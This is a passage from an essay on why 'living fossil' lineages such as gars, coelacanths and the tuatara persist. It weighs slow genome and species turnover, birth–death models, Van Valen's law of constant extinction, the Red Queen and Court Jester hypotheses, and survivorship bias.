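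Frank applies the same reasoning to cancer. The body has several defences against tumours, such as limits on cell division and a program that makes damaged cells kill themselves. If a lineage evolved another defence, a failure in an old one would matter less, so selection would maintain the old ones less strongly. They might then decay because selection favours versions that use fewer resources, or because harmful mutations accumulate. Frank expects the first process to matter more, since mutation is a relatively weak force. Once the old defences have decayed, the lineage cannot lose the new one without serious harm.

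Dependence can arise even if the protection brings no benefit at first. Some organisms edit their RNA before using it to make proteins, replacing the letter C with U at certain positions. At those positions, a G or an A in the DNA leads to the same protein, so drift can change one into the other. If the organism later lost the editing, it would make many of its proteins incorrectly. Frank suggests that Hsp90, the folding protein that hides some genetic variants, may create the same kind of dependence.

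Frank thinks this logic should apply to any system that evolves under selection for performance. But he admits that compelling biological examples are hard to find, because one would have to trace the origin of the protection and then the decay of the parts it protects. Lenski and colleagues describe a laboratory case that comes close. When several RNA viruses infect the same cell, each has the others' genes as a backup. Populations that evolved under these conditions lost some of their own robustness to mutation.

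The paradox bears on living fossils because an unchanged body could hide parts that have come to depend on their protection. Such a lineage might look as sturdy as its ancestors but be less able to survive without that protection. Unlike engineers, who can discard a design and start again, a lineage would have to rebuild its weakened parts while every generation still survived and bred. Frank therefore expects added protection to be irreversible in many cases.

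## Do living fossils last because their genomes and species turn over slowly?

A lineage might keep its form because its DNA seldom changes, which gives selection few new variants to act on. The form might also last because the lineage's species seldom split or die out, which limits the events that could alter or end that form.

Gars offer the best test of the idea that living fossils last because their genomes change slowly. These long-snouted freshwater fishes are among the "ganoids" that Darwin counted as living fossils. Only seven species survive, and the earliest known gars, from the Jurassic, already looked much like them.

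### How slowly gar genes change

In *The genomic signatures of evolutionary stasis*, Brownstein, MacGuigan and colleagues (2024) compared 1,105 exons, the stretches of a gene that carry the instructions for a protein, in 481 vertebrate species. For each major group, they used a family tree that other researchers had dated to estimate how fast each exon must have changed to produce the differences among the group's living species. Gars had the lowest average rate, followed by sturgeons and their relatives the paddlefishes. Some sister species in these groups separated more than 20 million years ago but still have identical DNA sequences in a good share of their exons.

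| Group | Species compared | Average rate (gars = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gars | 7 | 1 |
| Sturgeons and paddlefishes | 3 | 2 |
| Bichirs (African freshwater fishes) | 3 | 10 |
| Turtles | 22 | 38 |
| Crocodilians | 4 | 45 |
| Placental mammals | 42 | 230 |
| Birds | 60 | 240 |
| Teleosts, small sample | 7 | 83 |
| Teleosts, full sample | 292 | 730 |

Brownstein and colleagues wrote that gar exons evolve "between 0.5 and 3 orders of magnitude" more slowly than those of other groups, or about three to a thousand times more slowly. Only the comparison with the full sample of teleosts, the group of more than 35,000 species that includes most living fishes, comes near the upper figure. That gap shrinks from 730-fold to 83-fold when the comparison uses seven teleosts, the same number as gars.

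Part of the reason may be an artefact that Budd and Mann (2025) describe in *Evolutionary Tempo, Supertaxa, and Living Fossils*. A tree with more species has more branching points, which reveal changes that later ones would otherwise have hidden, so large groups can appear to evolve faster than they do. The highest rates are also hard to take literally. If the unit is changes per letter per million years, the full teleost figure of 0.063 implies about six changes at every letter in 100 million years, and genes that had changed so much would hardly be recognisable as the same genes. A ten- to ninetyfold gap is easier to defend than a thousandfold one, and is still very large.

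A later preprint, *Genomic Distortion of Jawed Vertebrate Phylogeny* (Brownstein, Yang and colleagues, 2026), supports the low rate in a different way. It used a statistical model to estimate dates and rates together. Without fossil dates for gars or for sturgeons and paddlefishes, the model put the last common ancestors of these living groups only 9 to 23 million years ago. But complete skeletons of gars that belong to the living group are about 97 million years old. The model favoured rates closer to those of the fishes' relatives, so it estimated too short a time from the small number of differences.

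### Few mutations, or strict selection?

Exons could change slowly because mutations are rare, or because selection removes nearly all of them. Some positions in a gene help distinguish these two explanations. A cell reads a gene three letters at a time, and each triplet specifies one building block of the protein. In many triplets, all four possible last letters specify the same building block. Geneticists call these positions fourfold degenerate sites. A mutation there leaves the protein unchanged, so selection should have little effect on it.

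For mutations that selection does not act on, the substitution rate equals the mutation rate. Suppose a population has *N* breeding individuals, each with two copies of a site, and each copy mutates with probability *u* per generation. Then 2*Nu* new variants appear every generation. Each starts as one copy among 2*N* and has a 1/(2*N*) chance of eventually replacing all the others by drift. The number that will do so is therefore 2*Nu* × 1/(2*N*) = *u* per generation, however large the population is.

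Brownstein and colleagues found that fourfold sites change more slowly in gars than in any other group they tested except crocodilians, which suggests that gars have a low mutation rate. The evidence for sturgeons is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, because the team left sturgeons and paddlefishes out of this test for lack of matching sequences. Oddly, in every group but gars, the fourfold sites changed more slowly than the exons as a whole, although sites free of selection should change faster. Brownstein and colleagues suggest that selection may favour some triplets over others that code for the same amino acid. They also point out that they pooled the fourfold sites but analysed the exons one at a time, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable. The unexpected result may be another sign that the exon averages for the faster groups are too high.

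Nobody has established why gars would mutate so rarely. Brownstein and colleagues speculate that gars and sturgeons repair their DNA unusually well. They cite work that suggests sturgeons have highly effective repair, perhaps because of differences in the activity of the repair gene *xpc*, but they did not measure repair in gars. A long generation time would also lower the rate per million years, as it may in the coelacanth, so slow change at these sites does not by itself imply unusually good repair. In their 2026 preprint, Brownstein and colleagues call the mechanism unclear and mention a second candidate, the suppression of mobile DNA.

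### Hybrids between gars that split 105 million years ago

Slow substitution might also explain why there are so few species of gar. When two populations stop interbreeding, each collects its own DNA changes. Suppose their ancestor had variant *a* of one gene and variant *b* of another, and one population replaces *a* with *A* while the other replaces *b* with *B*. Selection has acted on *A* with *b* and on *B* with *a*, but never on *A* with *B*. If *A* and *B* work badly together, hybrids will be sickly or sterile, even though neither population ever went through a harmful stage. Biologists call this a Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibility.

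These clashes build up faster and faster. If *K* changes separate two populations, *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs of changes could clash, or roughly *K*²/2. If each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of clashing, 1,000 changes give an average of 0.5 clashes and 10,000 changes give 50. A lineage that changes ten times more slowly has a hundredth as many clashes after the same time, and needs ten times as long to reach the same number. With the 83-fold difference in rate from the small teleost sample, two gars that split 105 million years ago would be about as incompatible as two teleosts that split 1.3 million years ago.

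Alligator gars and longnose gars split about 105 million years ago, and they still interbreed in rivers in Texas. Brownstein and colleagues examined 1,223 DNA positions where the two species consistently differ. Fish with intermediate skulls carried DNA from both species in the proportions expected of first-generation hybrids. Another fish appeared to be the offspring of a hybrid and an alligator gar, which would mean that some hybrids are fertile. The most distant cross previously recorded in the wild was between two kinds of fern that had separated about 58 million years ago.

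The hybrids are well documented, but the evidence that they can breed in the wild is thin because it depends on that one fish. One of the paper's statistical methods did not firmly classify any fish as a second-generation cross. Paddlefish and Russian sturgeon, whose lineages separated about 130 million years ago, have also produced hybrids in the laboratory, but it is unclear whether those hybrids are fertile.

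Brownstein and colleagues then compared vertebrate groups and found that the divergence time of the most distantly related pair known to hybridise drops steeply as the substitution rate rises, as the theory predicts. This supports the theory but isn't a strict test of it, because that divergence time also depends on how hard people have looked for hybrids and on how old the group is.

The history of the gars is harder to reconcile with this idea. The two living genera have shared North America for more than 55 million years, yet the 2024 team found no sign in 770 exons that they had exchanged genes in the distant past. Mitochondrial DNA, which offspring inherit from the mother, shows that all the wild hybrids had alligator gar mothers. Laboratory crosses with alligator gar fathers have also produced living young, so the pattern probably comes from behaviour or numbers. For example, female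 alligator gars lay far more eggs, and in years without floods the species may have to share spawning grounds.

If differences in habits kept the two genera apart for so long, speciation in gars does not require sterile hybrids. Slow substitution could still matter early in speciation. Two recently separated populations may meet again before their habits diverge, and if nothing prevents them from interbreeding, they will merge. That would make new gar species rarer, but nobody has shown that it happened.

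### What the new gar genomes add

Exons make up only a small part of a genome. *Stable genome structures in living fossil fishes* (2026) reports nearly complete genomes of the alligator gar and the longnose gar, and compares them with those of the spotted gar and other vertebrates. The alligator gar's sequence was up to 83.35% identical to the reconstructed genome of the common ancestor of the longnose and spotted gars. The order of genes along gar chromosomes has changed so little that it resembles a frog's more than a zebrafish's, although zebrafish are much closer relatives of gars.

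Gars also have few active mobile elements. When such an element copies itself, the copies start out identical and then collect mutations, so copies that are still alike must be recent. The team counted the elements that differed by less than 10% from the reconstructed original. Alligator gars had gained these at the lowest rate among the vertebrates compared, and gars had the fewest copies. The coelacanth genome, by contrast, is rich in mobile elements, some of which have moved fairly recently. The team acknowledges that its search may have missed elements found in only one lineage.

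Mobile elements can break and rearrange chromosomes, so less active ones would help explain why gar chromosomes have stayed in order, but not why single DNA letters rarely change. On that question, the team reports signs of positive selection, which favours new variants, in 91 genes involved in DNA repair and genome stability. This fits the repair hypothesis, but a gene can change under selection without repairing DNA any better.

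The 83.35% figure also shows how much has changed. If it holds for the alligator gar's whole genome, about a billion letters long, roughly 170 million letters differ. Humans and chimpanzees differ at little more than 1% of their letters, yet their bodies differ more obviously than those of two gars. A low mutation rate may have slowed the gars' evolution, but it cannot have left them without variation for 100 million years. Something else, most likely selection, must have kept so many changes from altering the body.

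The team also looked for traces of old interbreeding in living gars. In data from 69 fish, it found signs of some gene flow between the two genera, which the 2024 study had not detected with less data. The species have still remained strongly distinct.

### The coelacanth and the tuatara

The 2024 study found that most living fossils do not have slowly evolving genes, which weakens this as a general explanation for why they last. It estimated that the genomes of coelacanths, lungfishes and the tuatara all change at rates close to those of most other vertebrates. Brownstein and colleagues conclude that something outside the genome, such as a stable environment or isolation on islands, may have helped these lineages to persist.

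For the coelacanth, this contradicts both the earlier studies that found slowly evolving protein-coding genes and the 2026 gar study. In that study's family tree, built from about 43 million positions in the aligned genomes, the coelacanth has the shortest branch, meaning the fewest changes. Yet according to the abstract, gars are the slowest-changing vertebrates in both sequence and structure. In another of the study's tests, gars evolved at about the same rate as most of the other supposed living fossils.

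The 2024 estimate of the coelacanth's rate may be too high, because the team measured it on a tree that otherwise contained only lungfishes and amphibians. The 2026 preprint shows that when a model estimates the rates of slow and fast fishes together, the estimates are pulled towards each other, and something similar could have happened here. On balance, the evidence still suggests that the coelacanth's genes evolve slowly, though how slowly is uncertain.

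Published accounts of how fast the tuatara evolves disagree. The 2008 announcement described it as the fastest-evolving vertebrate then known, the 2024 study puts it near the average, and the 2026 gar study, citing the tuatara genome, lists it among lineages whose protein-coding genes change slowly. They disagree partly because they concern different DNA. The 2008 figure came from a short stretch of mitochondrial DNA, which often changes much faster than the rest of the genome, so it is little evidence about the genes that build a skeleton. The claim that the tuatara combines very fast genetic change with a static body therefore no longer has much support. The evidence still supports a more modest claim, that the tuatara's jaw has changed slowly while its genes changed at a rate somewhere between slow and ordinary.

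Leong, Uesaka and Irie (2022), in *Distinguishing Evolutionary Conservation from Derivedness*, argue that we should not expect rates of genetic and bodily change to match. Studies of molecular rates usually compare only genes that every species in the sample has in exactly one copy. Among 13 species of vertebrates, starfish relatives and other animals, they found only 271 such genes, about 1.5% of the genes in a typical genome. This method leaves out genes that a lineage has gained, lost or duplicated, which may matter more for new body parts. A lineage's shared genes could therefore change slowly while its body changes a lot, or the reverse.

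So a slowly evolving genome seems to be common among living fossil fishes but isn't required for a body to stay the same. The other possibility is that species turn over slowly in living fossil lineages.

### Survival by chance

The simplest model of a clade's history treats each species like a lottery ticket. In any short interval, every species has the same small chance of splitting in two and the same small chance of dying out, whatever it looks like and however many relatives it has. David Kendall worked out the mathematics of such birth–death models in 1948. Let *m* be the rate of both events, per species per million years, and start with a single species. The probability that the clade still has at least one species after *t* million years is

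1/(1 + *mt*)

Because speciation and extinction balance, the expected number of species per clade stays at one, counting extinct clades as zero. If only a fraction 1/(1 + *mt*) of clades survive, the survivors must average 1 + *mt* species.

With *m* = 0.5, a clade has a 2% chance of lasting 100 million years, and the survivors average 51 species. With *m* = 0.01, half of all clades last that long, and the survivors average two species. The slow clades are more likely to last because they have fewer chances to die out, though they also have fewer chances to multiply. They are no better adapted than the fast clades, nor fitter in any other sense.

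This produces something like living fossils without any special mechanism. Suppose 10,000 clades all began 100 million years ago, 9,900 with fast turnover and 100 with slow turnover. About 194 of the fast clades would survive, and about 25 of those (13%) would have seven species or fewer, as gars do. About 50 of the slow clades would survive, nearly all that small. Two-thirds of the old, small clades would therefore come from the 1% that turned over slowly. Someone who looked only at the survivors would find a strong link between great age, few species and slow turnover, and might search for something that had protected them.

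However, 0.01 is extreme, because it implies that an average species lasts 100 million years, and no single species of living fossil is known to have lasted that long. Budd and Mann regard about a million years as typical. With *m* = 0.1, which implies an average of ten million years, 9% of clades would survive for 100 million years, and the survivors would average 11 species. Slow turnover still helps a great deal at that rate, but any particular clade would probably die out.

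The same reasoning applies to phyla, the largest divisions of the animal kingdom. Most go back about 500 million years, and some have very few species. Richard Strathmann and Montgomery Slatkin named the puzzle in the title of their 1983 paper, *The improbability of animal phyla with few species*. If *m* is 0.5, a lineage has about a one in 13,000 chance of surviving for 500 million years and ending up with five species or fewer. If *m* is 0.01, the chance is about one in ten. Small, ancient phyla are therefore much less surprising if some animals turn over slowly than if all turn over at the usual speed. The calculation doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, a small phylum could have been large for most of its history and shrunk recently, as the tuatara's clade did.

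Bennett, Sutton and Turvey reached a similar conclusion in 2017 from the shape of evolutionary trees. They simulated thousands of trees in which a species' chances of splitting and dying out depended on its isolation, meaning how long ago it had separated from its nearest living relatives. The simulated trees looked most like real ones when isolated lineages had low rates of both speciation and extinction. If only their speciation rate had been low, these lineages would probably have died out soon.

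### Budd and Mann's tempo

Budd and Mann built a model in which lineages inherit slowness and gradually lose it. Each species has a tempo, a number that multiplies its rates of speciation and extinction. They assume that the tempo also multiplies the rates at which DNA and body form change. A species with a tempo of one splits at a rate of 0.51 per million years and goes extinct at a rate of 0.5, and at a tempo of one-fiftieth both rates are fifty times lower. The tempo changes at random but tends to return to an average, and it changes more slowly in slow lineages.

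A slow tempo delays extinction without making it any less likely in the end. Let *q* be the probability that a clade founded by one species eventually dies out. The founder either goes extinct before splitting, with probability 0.5/1.01, or splits first, with probability 0.51/1.01. After a split, both branches die out with probability *q*². So *q* = 0.5/1.01 + (0.51/1.01)*q*². The solutions are *q* = 1 and *q* = 0.5/0.51, or about 98%, and the second is correct when speciation is faster than extinction. The tempo multiplies both rates equally, so it cancels out of these fractions. It does change how long the process takes, as the survival probabilities below show. For simplicity, each clade's tempo is constant in these calculations.

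| Time since the clade began | Still alive at tempo 1 | Still alive at tempo 1/50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million years | 17% | 91% |
| 100 million years | 3% | 50% |
| 500 million years | 2% | 17% |
| No limit | 2% | 2% |

The slow clade takes 500 million years to reach the point the fast one reached in 10 million. In the full model, a slow clade's tempo eventually drifts back to the average, but this can take hundreds of millions of years. Until then, the clade has few species and changes little.

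The model also predicts that small, slow clades should often be the closest relatives of very large ones. Budd and Mann solved its equations numerically for clades 500 million years old and found that a few enormous clades would hold most of the species. Surviving clades would average about 60,000 species, but a third of them would have fewer than 1,000. After a clade's first split, the larger branch has about a 50% chance of ending up at least twenty times the size of the smaller, compared with 10% in the simple model with constant rates.

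Gars fit this description well. Their closest relatives are the two living species of bowfin, and together the two groups have nine species, while their sister group, the teleosts, has more than 35,000. If rates were constant, every way of dividing the total between the two sides would be equally likely, and a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 cases. But biologists noticed this pair because it was lopsided, and the tree of life has so many pairs of sister groups that a one-in-2,000 case is bound to exist somewhere. The stronger evidence for varying rates is that lopsided pairs are common, as with birds, which have about 10,000 species, and crocodilians, which have a few dozen at most.

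The model's weak point is its assumption that DNA, body form and species numbers all change at one tempo. Budd and Mann assumed a perfect link partly to keep the mathematics manageable, and they note that not all studies have found a clear connection between molecular change and the formation of species. Gars and sturgeons fit the model, with slowly changing DNA, little change in form and few species. Tadpole shrimps do not, because their species have multiplied while their bodies stayed the same. The tuatara does not fit either if its genes really change at an ordinary rate. The model better explains why small, old clades exist than why their members look ancient.

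Slow speciation could still help keep a lineage's form constant if Futuyma was right that speciation makes local changes last. A lineage that seldom splits would then seldom keep the changes its populations had gained. So slow genetic change and slow speciation might both contribute to the constant form of gars, but the evidence so far shows only that the two occur together.

### Extinct living fossils

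Only surviving lineages are called living fossils, so looking back from the present gives a biased picture. In the example with *m* = 0.01, half of the slow clades disappeared within 100 million years, though they were just as slow as the ones that lasted. Studying only living fossils cannot show whether a trait helped them survive or was also present in the clades that vanished. A naturalist in the Late Cretaceous might well have chosen the long-lasting coelacanth *Mawsonia*, now extinct, over the ancestors of *Latimeria* as the best example of a lasting form.

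Extinct groups provide a fairer test of whether slow turnover goes with long survival, because they were not chosen for having survived to the present. In *Longevity of orders is related to the longevity of their constituent genera*, Bornholdt, Sneppen and Westphal examined 159 extinct orders (groups of related families), containing 18,534 genera, from a database of fossil marine animals. Orders with longer-lived genera lasted longer, and the increase was more than proportional. If one order's genera lasted four times as long as another's, the order tended to last about eight times as long.

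Some of this link is built in, because an order cannot end before its longest-lived genus does. It also depends on how taxonomists name genera, since a genus may seem to last only because its fossils are hard to tell apart. But these problems do not obviously explain a second result from Bornholdt and colleagues, that the number of genera in an order made surprisingly little difference to how long it lasted. Orders with fewer than three genera at a time lasted 111 million years on average, and those with more than thirty lasted only about twice as long, 235 million years.

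If genera died out independently, large orders should have been much safer, because every genus would have had to die out separately. The weak effect of order size suggests that related genera often disappear together. Birth–death models assume that species die out independently, so they probably overstate how much protection a clade gains from having many species, and exaggerate the disadvantage of groups as small as the gars. When one event can remove all of a clade's members at once, having many members gives little safety, and how well each one endures matters more. Among the 77 orders that lived only in the Palaeozoic, which ended about 250 million years ago, those with long-lived genera had also lasted disproportionately long before they died out.

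## Does standing still raise the risk of extinction?

Birth–death models assume that a species' chance of dying out does not depend on how long it has existed. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen reported roughly this pattern in real groups of animals. He explained it by proposing that every species has to keep evolving because the species around it do. If he was right, a lineage that stands still should be in danger of extinction, and the survival of living fossils is a puzzle.

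### Van Valen's straight lines

Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" was the first article in *Evolutionary Theory*, a journal he founded and edited, according to the University of Oslo. As Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* explains, he collected the geological lifespans of 25,000 taxonomic groups. For a large group such as the brachiopods, sea animals with two shells, he worked out how long each family had lasted. He then plotted how many families had reached each age, using a logarithmic scale for the number of families, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. The paper contains six and a half pages of these curves, according to Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010).

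The shape of a survivorship curve shows how the risk of death changes with age (Žliobaitė 2024, *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*). The curve gets steeper with age if the old are more likely to die, as among people in rich countries, and shallower if the young are. A straight line means the risk is the same at every age, and most of Van Valen's lines were close to straight.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of a group's genera go extinct every 5 million years, whatever their age. After 5 million years 90% remain, after 10 million 81%, and after *t* million years a fraction 0.9^(*t*/5). About 12% remain after 100 million years and about one in 4,600 after 400 million. A genus that has already lasted 300 million years has the same 12% chance of lasting another 100 million as a genus that has just appeared.

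Van Valen's law of constant extinction holds that a group's risk of extinction does not depend on its age. In *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979), he limited the law to groups whose members live in similar ways, and noted that the constant rate differs from one group to another. A rate that is constant with age can also change over geological time. *Decline in extinction rates* finds that the intensity of extinction among marine animals has fallen over about the last 540 million years, roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed.

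### From the lines to the Red Queen

The straight lines puzzled Van Valen because natural selection should make species better adapted over time, so an old species should be harder to drive extinct than a new one. Since age seemed to give no protection, he inferred that each species' surroundings must get worse about as fast as the species improves, mainly, he thought, because of other species. Kitchell and Hoffman describe the underlying assumption that whatever one species gains, others must lose unless they evolve in response. Van Valen later expressed this assumption in terms of the energy that each species controls and can use to expand, in *Evolution as a Zero Sum Game for Energy*.

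For example, suppose eight species share a habitat that supplies 1,000 units of food energy. One species takes 300 units and the other seven take 100 each. If the first evolves a better way to feed and takes 330, the others are left with about 96 each. A species that never responds and loses the same proportion in each of 25 such rounds ends up with a third of its original share. Van Valen named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that in her country you have to run as fast as you can just to stay in the same place.

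The lines are weak evidence for this explanation, because a constant risk would also result if species died from outside shocks unrelated to how well adapted they were. Bornholdt and colleagues found that genus lifetimes within a single order of marine animals fit Van Valen's pattern well. They suggested that related genera inherit a similar level of stability, and that each then dies through a random outside event, such as a change in the climate or in a competitor. The lines alone don't show which of these causes is responsible.

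Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) accept that other organisms, which compete for limited local resources, pose most of the challenges an organism must adapt to. But they reject Van Valen's assumption that adaptation is continuous. If rivals improve only in occasional bursts, a species that stands still between bursts does not fall behind them.

### Constant extinction, coevolution and sex

Biologists now use "Red Queen" for at least three different claims. Van Valen's law concerns how extinction risk varies with age, over millions of years. *Running with the Red Queen*, a 2014 review, describes how he proposed evolution within species to explain this pattern between species, and how the name came to stand for the explanation. In this sense, the Red Queen hypothesis is that enemies such as hosts and parasites keep evolving against each other, so neither gains a lasting advantage. This can happen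 within a few dozen generations. The hypothesis could be true even if extinction risk varied greatly with age, because species might be dying out for other reasons.

The third claim is that parasites explain why so many organisms reproduce sexually, despite a large disadvantage. Suppose that every female has four surviving offspring. A female who clones herself has four daughters, while one who mates has two daughters and two sons, and the sons bear no young. The ratio of clones to sexual females should therefore double each generation. But parasites adapt to the most common kinds of host, and clones are nearly identical genetically, so parasites adapted to one can infect the rest. Sex produces new combinations of genes, some of which the parasites have not adapted to.

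Levi Morran and colleagues tested the second and third claims together in 2011, using the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that can kill worms that eat it. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites, which can either fertilise their own eggs or mate with the rare males. The team used mutations to make some populations that could only self-fertilise and others that could only mate, and left a third set able to do either. For 30 generations, they exposed populations of each kind to one of three treatments: dead bacteria, live bacteria from an unchanging stock, or live bacteria that could evolve with the worms. For the last treatment, they bred the bacteria from worms that had died soon after exposure, which selected for bacteria that killed quickly.

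Every self-fertilising worm population that faced evolving bacteria died out within 20 generations. Those that faced unchanging bacteria survived, as did all the populations that could reproduce only by mating. In populations that could do either, about 20% of offspring came from mating at the start. This share rose to more than 70% and stayed high when the bacteria evolved, but rose and then fell back when they did not.

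The worm experiment is strong evidence that failing to keep up with an evolving enemy can be fatal. The self-fertilising worms survived bacteria that were deadly but unchanging, so the populations died out because the bacteria kept changing. However, conditions were much harsher than they usually are in nature, because the worms could not escape and the experimenters selected the deadliest bacteria in every generation.

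Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues found a natural example in 2007, in the mud of a Belgian pond. The dormant eggs of water fleas can survive there for decades, as can the spores of a bacterium that infects them. The team hatched water fleas from different layers of mud and exposed them to parasites from the same layer, from an older layer and from a younger one. Parasites were generally better at infecting water fleas from their own time than those from a few years earlier or later. But their ability to infect the hosts of their own time changed little over the decades, as expected if each side kept evolving in response to the other without gaining a lasting advantage.

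The best explanation is that parasites adapt to whichever host genotypes are common, and those genotypes then become rare and are replaced by others, until the parasites adapt to those too. The earlier genotypes can later become common again, so a population may evolve constantly for a very long time without any long-term trend. Changes in disease resistance might not show in the body at all, and a palaeontologist who compared fossil water fleas from the top and bottom of the mud could well conclude that they had not evolved.

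### Does the risk change with age?

Later studies of Van Valen's law have given mixed results. Žliobaitė tested it on fossil mammal species from the last 66 million years, since earlier tests on mammals had used genera or families. A straight line was the best fit in 16 of the 19 orders with enough data, though it fitted one of the 16 poorly. The risk seemed to rise with age in the other three, which have few fossils. It also seemed to rise among hominins, the group that includes humans, but Žliobaitė suspects this may be partly because researchers have split hominin fossils into too many species.

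Researchers using other methods have found that the risk varies with age. In 2008 Seth Finnegan and colleagues reported that older genera of marine animals were less likely to go extinct than younger ones, even after allowing for how widespread they were and how many species they had. Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues (2025), in *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays*, used more than 20,000 fossils from the last 145 million years and a model that allowed both very young and very old species to be at high risk. They found that young species were more vulnerable throughout, especially those less than 4 million years old.

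Kocáková and colleagues also summarise earlier, conflicting results for other groups. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* examines insects around the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago.

| Group | At greater risk |
|---|---|
| Sharks and rays | The young, in calm periods and in crises |
| Ammonoids (extinct relatives of squid), bryozoans, mammalian carnivores | The young |
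| Trilobites, conodonts (small eel-like animals), North American mammals | The old |
| Graptolites (colonial plankton, now extinct) | The young in calm periods, neither when extinction was moderately high, the old in mass extinctions |
| Insects around the end of the Permian | Neither in calm periods, the old in the mass extinction |

Some of the disagreement must come from the methods. Žliobaitė's carnivore data fit a straight line, which implies a constant risk of extinction, but another study found that recently evolved carnivores were at greater risk. Species that last only a short time are the least likely to leave fossils, so a simple count misses many early extinctions. Newer models try to correct for this. It also matters whether a study counts species or genera. A new genus usually has a single species, so one extinction ends it, whereas an older genus may have gained several. If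 the risk were constant for species, it should be higher for young genera, and Van Valen's law could not hold exactly at both levels.

### Survivors that never improved

Young genera might be at greater risk than old ones because lineages get tougher as they age, but the same pattern would appear if no lineage ever changed. Suppose a group starts with 100 fragile genera, half of which die in every 10 million years, and 100 tough ones, of which 10% die. In the first 10 million years the group loses 30% of its genera. After 30 million years about 12 fragile genera and 73 tough ones are left, and the group loses only 16% in the next 10 million years because most of the fragile genera have gone.

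The preprint *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this effect alone could account for the marine record. Its model gave each genus a random, fixed toughness when it appeared. At each of the 84 extinction events analysed, the model removed the weakest genera until the losses matched those in the fossil record. With no adjustable parameters, it explained 25% of the variation in how survival depended on age, but it made old genera too likely to survive, because a genus that had survived a severe event could never die in a milder one.

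They then added luck to the model by randomly raising or lowering each genus's toughness for each event. With the amount of luck that best fitted the data, the model explained 64% of the variation, and about 57% of its extinctions were of genera tough enough to have survived without bad luck. Letting toughness also rise or fall steadily with age hardly improved the fit, and the best-fitting rate of change was almost zero.

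The preprint is evidence against the idea that a lineage generally becomes safer by persisting, and equally against the idea that it wears out. It does not show what happens to any one lineage, as Tikhonov and colleagues point out, because gains in some genera could cancel losses in others. But it suggests that long survival is weaker evidence of good adaptation than it seems, because a very old genus is probably tougher than average but has also been lucky.

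James Saulsbury and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2024, described in the University of Kansas' *Scientists may have cracked the 'aging process' in species*. They used the neutral theory of biodiversity, in which all species are equally good competitors for limited resources and their numbers rise and fall by chance. A new species starts with few individuals, so it often dies out early. If it becomes common it is much safer, but competitors can still replace it. The theory closely matched the lifespans of graptolite species. Saulsbury regards it as similar to the Red Queen, since both involve a struggle over a fixed supply of resources. But unlike the Red Queen, neutral theory implies that a lineage that stops evolving is at no greater risk of extinction, because no species ever becomes a better competitor than another.

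The good fit is only weak evidence for neutral theory, because a model in which species do not compete at all also produces a higher risk for young species (Johnson 2025, *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*). Neutral theory also requires rare species to be more vulnerable than common ones. *Abundance does not predict extinction risk in the fossil record* tested this on two sets of radiolarians (plankton with glassy skeletons), of 189 and 101 species, and found that abundance did not predict which species went extinct.

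Johnson also argues that the Red Queen hypothesis is compatible with a higher extinction risk for young species, for example because a new species often lives in a small area. This is a fair defence of the idea that enemies drive each other's evolution, but it gives up Van Valen's original evidence for that idea. If the hypothesis allows the risk to be constant, higher for young species or higher for old ones, the shape of a survival curve is little evidence for or against it.

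### The Court Jester

In 2001 the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky named the main alternative to the Red Queen the Court Jester. In this view, the main causes of evolution and extinction are changes in the physical environment, such as shifts in climate, mountain building and volcanic eruptions. Like a jester's jokes, these changes come regardless of what species have been doing. Barnosky examined the two ideas using fossil mammals from the northern Rocky Mountains that lived before, during and after a period of warming in the Miocene.

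If the Red Queen view is right, a lineage that stands still should gradually lose ground to rivals even when the climate is steady. The Court Jester view implies that it should be safe until conditions change, when it may die out suddenly along with many others.

Sharks and rays show some of the sudden losses that the Court Jester view predicts. Kocáková and colleagues estimate the group's ordinary extinction rate at about 0.02 per species per million years, which gives a species a 2% chance of dying out in a million years. The rate peaked at 0.88 at the end of the Cretaceous, or a chance of about 59%, and five other periods had rates at least three times the ordinary one. Coelacanths may also fit, because tectonic activity was the best predictor of how fast they evolved, though that estimate was very uncertain.

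Barnosky suggested that the two views might hold at different scales, and Michael Benton developed the idea in 2009. Competition, predation and disease would shape species locally and over short periods, while climate and geology would dominate across continents and millions of years. This is plausible, and the studies of the laboratory worms and the Belgian pond do cover short periods. But long, slow competition is hard to see in fossils, while a volcanic eruption or a cooling climate leaves plenty of evidence in the rocks. The fossil record could therefore make the Court Jester look more important than it was.

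Two studies of mammals suggest that competition matters over millions of years. Tiago Quental and Charles Marshall (2013) examined 19 groups of land mammals that had died out or were in decline. The drop in new genera contributed as much to the groups' decline as the rise in extinctions. They interpreted this as a failure to keep up with worsening conditions, which is the Red Queen applied to whole groups. In 2017 Indrė Žliobaitė, Mikael Fortelius and Nils Stenseth noted that species and genera usually spread, reach a peak and then decline, which seems to conflict with Van Valen's law. They concluded that competitors mainly determine when a group stops expanding, while the physical environment mainly determines when it disappears. On their account, competitors could stop a lineage from expanding early on, and it could still persist for a very long time in a smaller area.

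### Old is not the same as unchanged

Nearly all of this evidence concerns age, and an old lineage may have changed a great deal. Kocáková and colleagues mention stasis as one reason old species might be vulnerable, since a lineage that has stopped changing may be less able to adapt to new conditions. But they did not measure how much each species had changed, and neither did the other studies of age and extinction. To test the idea, researchers would have to compare how soon lineages that changed died out with how soon related ones that did not change died out.

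Such a test would be biased, because palaeontologists recognise species by shape. When a lineage changes enough, they give it a new name, and the old species appears to have gone extinct although its descendants are alive. Johnson lists this false extinction among the reasons young species seem to be at high risk. A lineage that doesn't change shape isn't renamed, so static species would seem to last longer than changing ones even if both were equally likely to die out.

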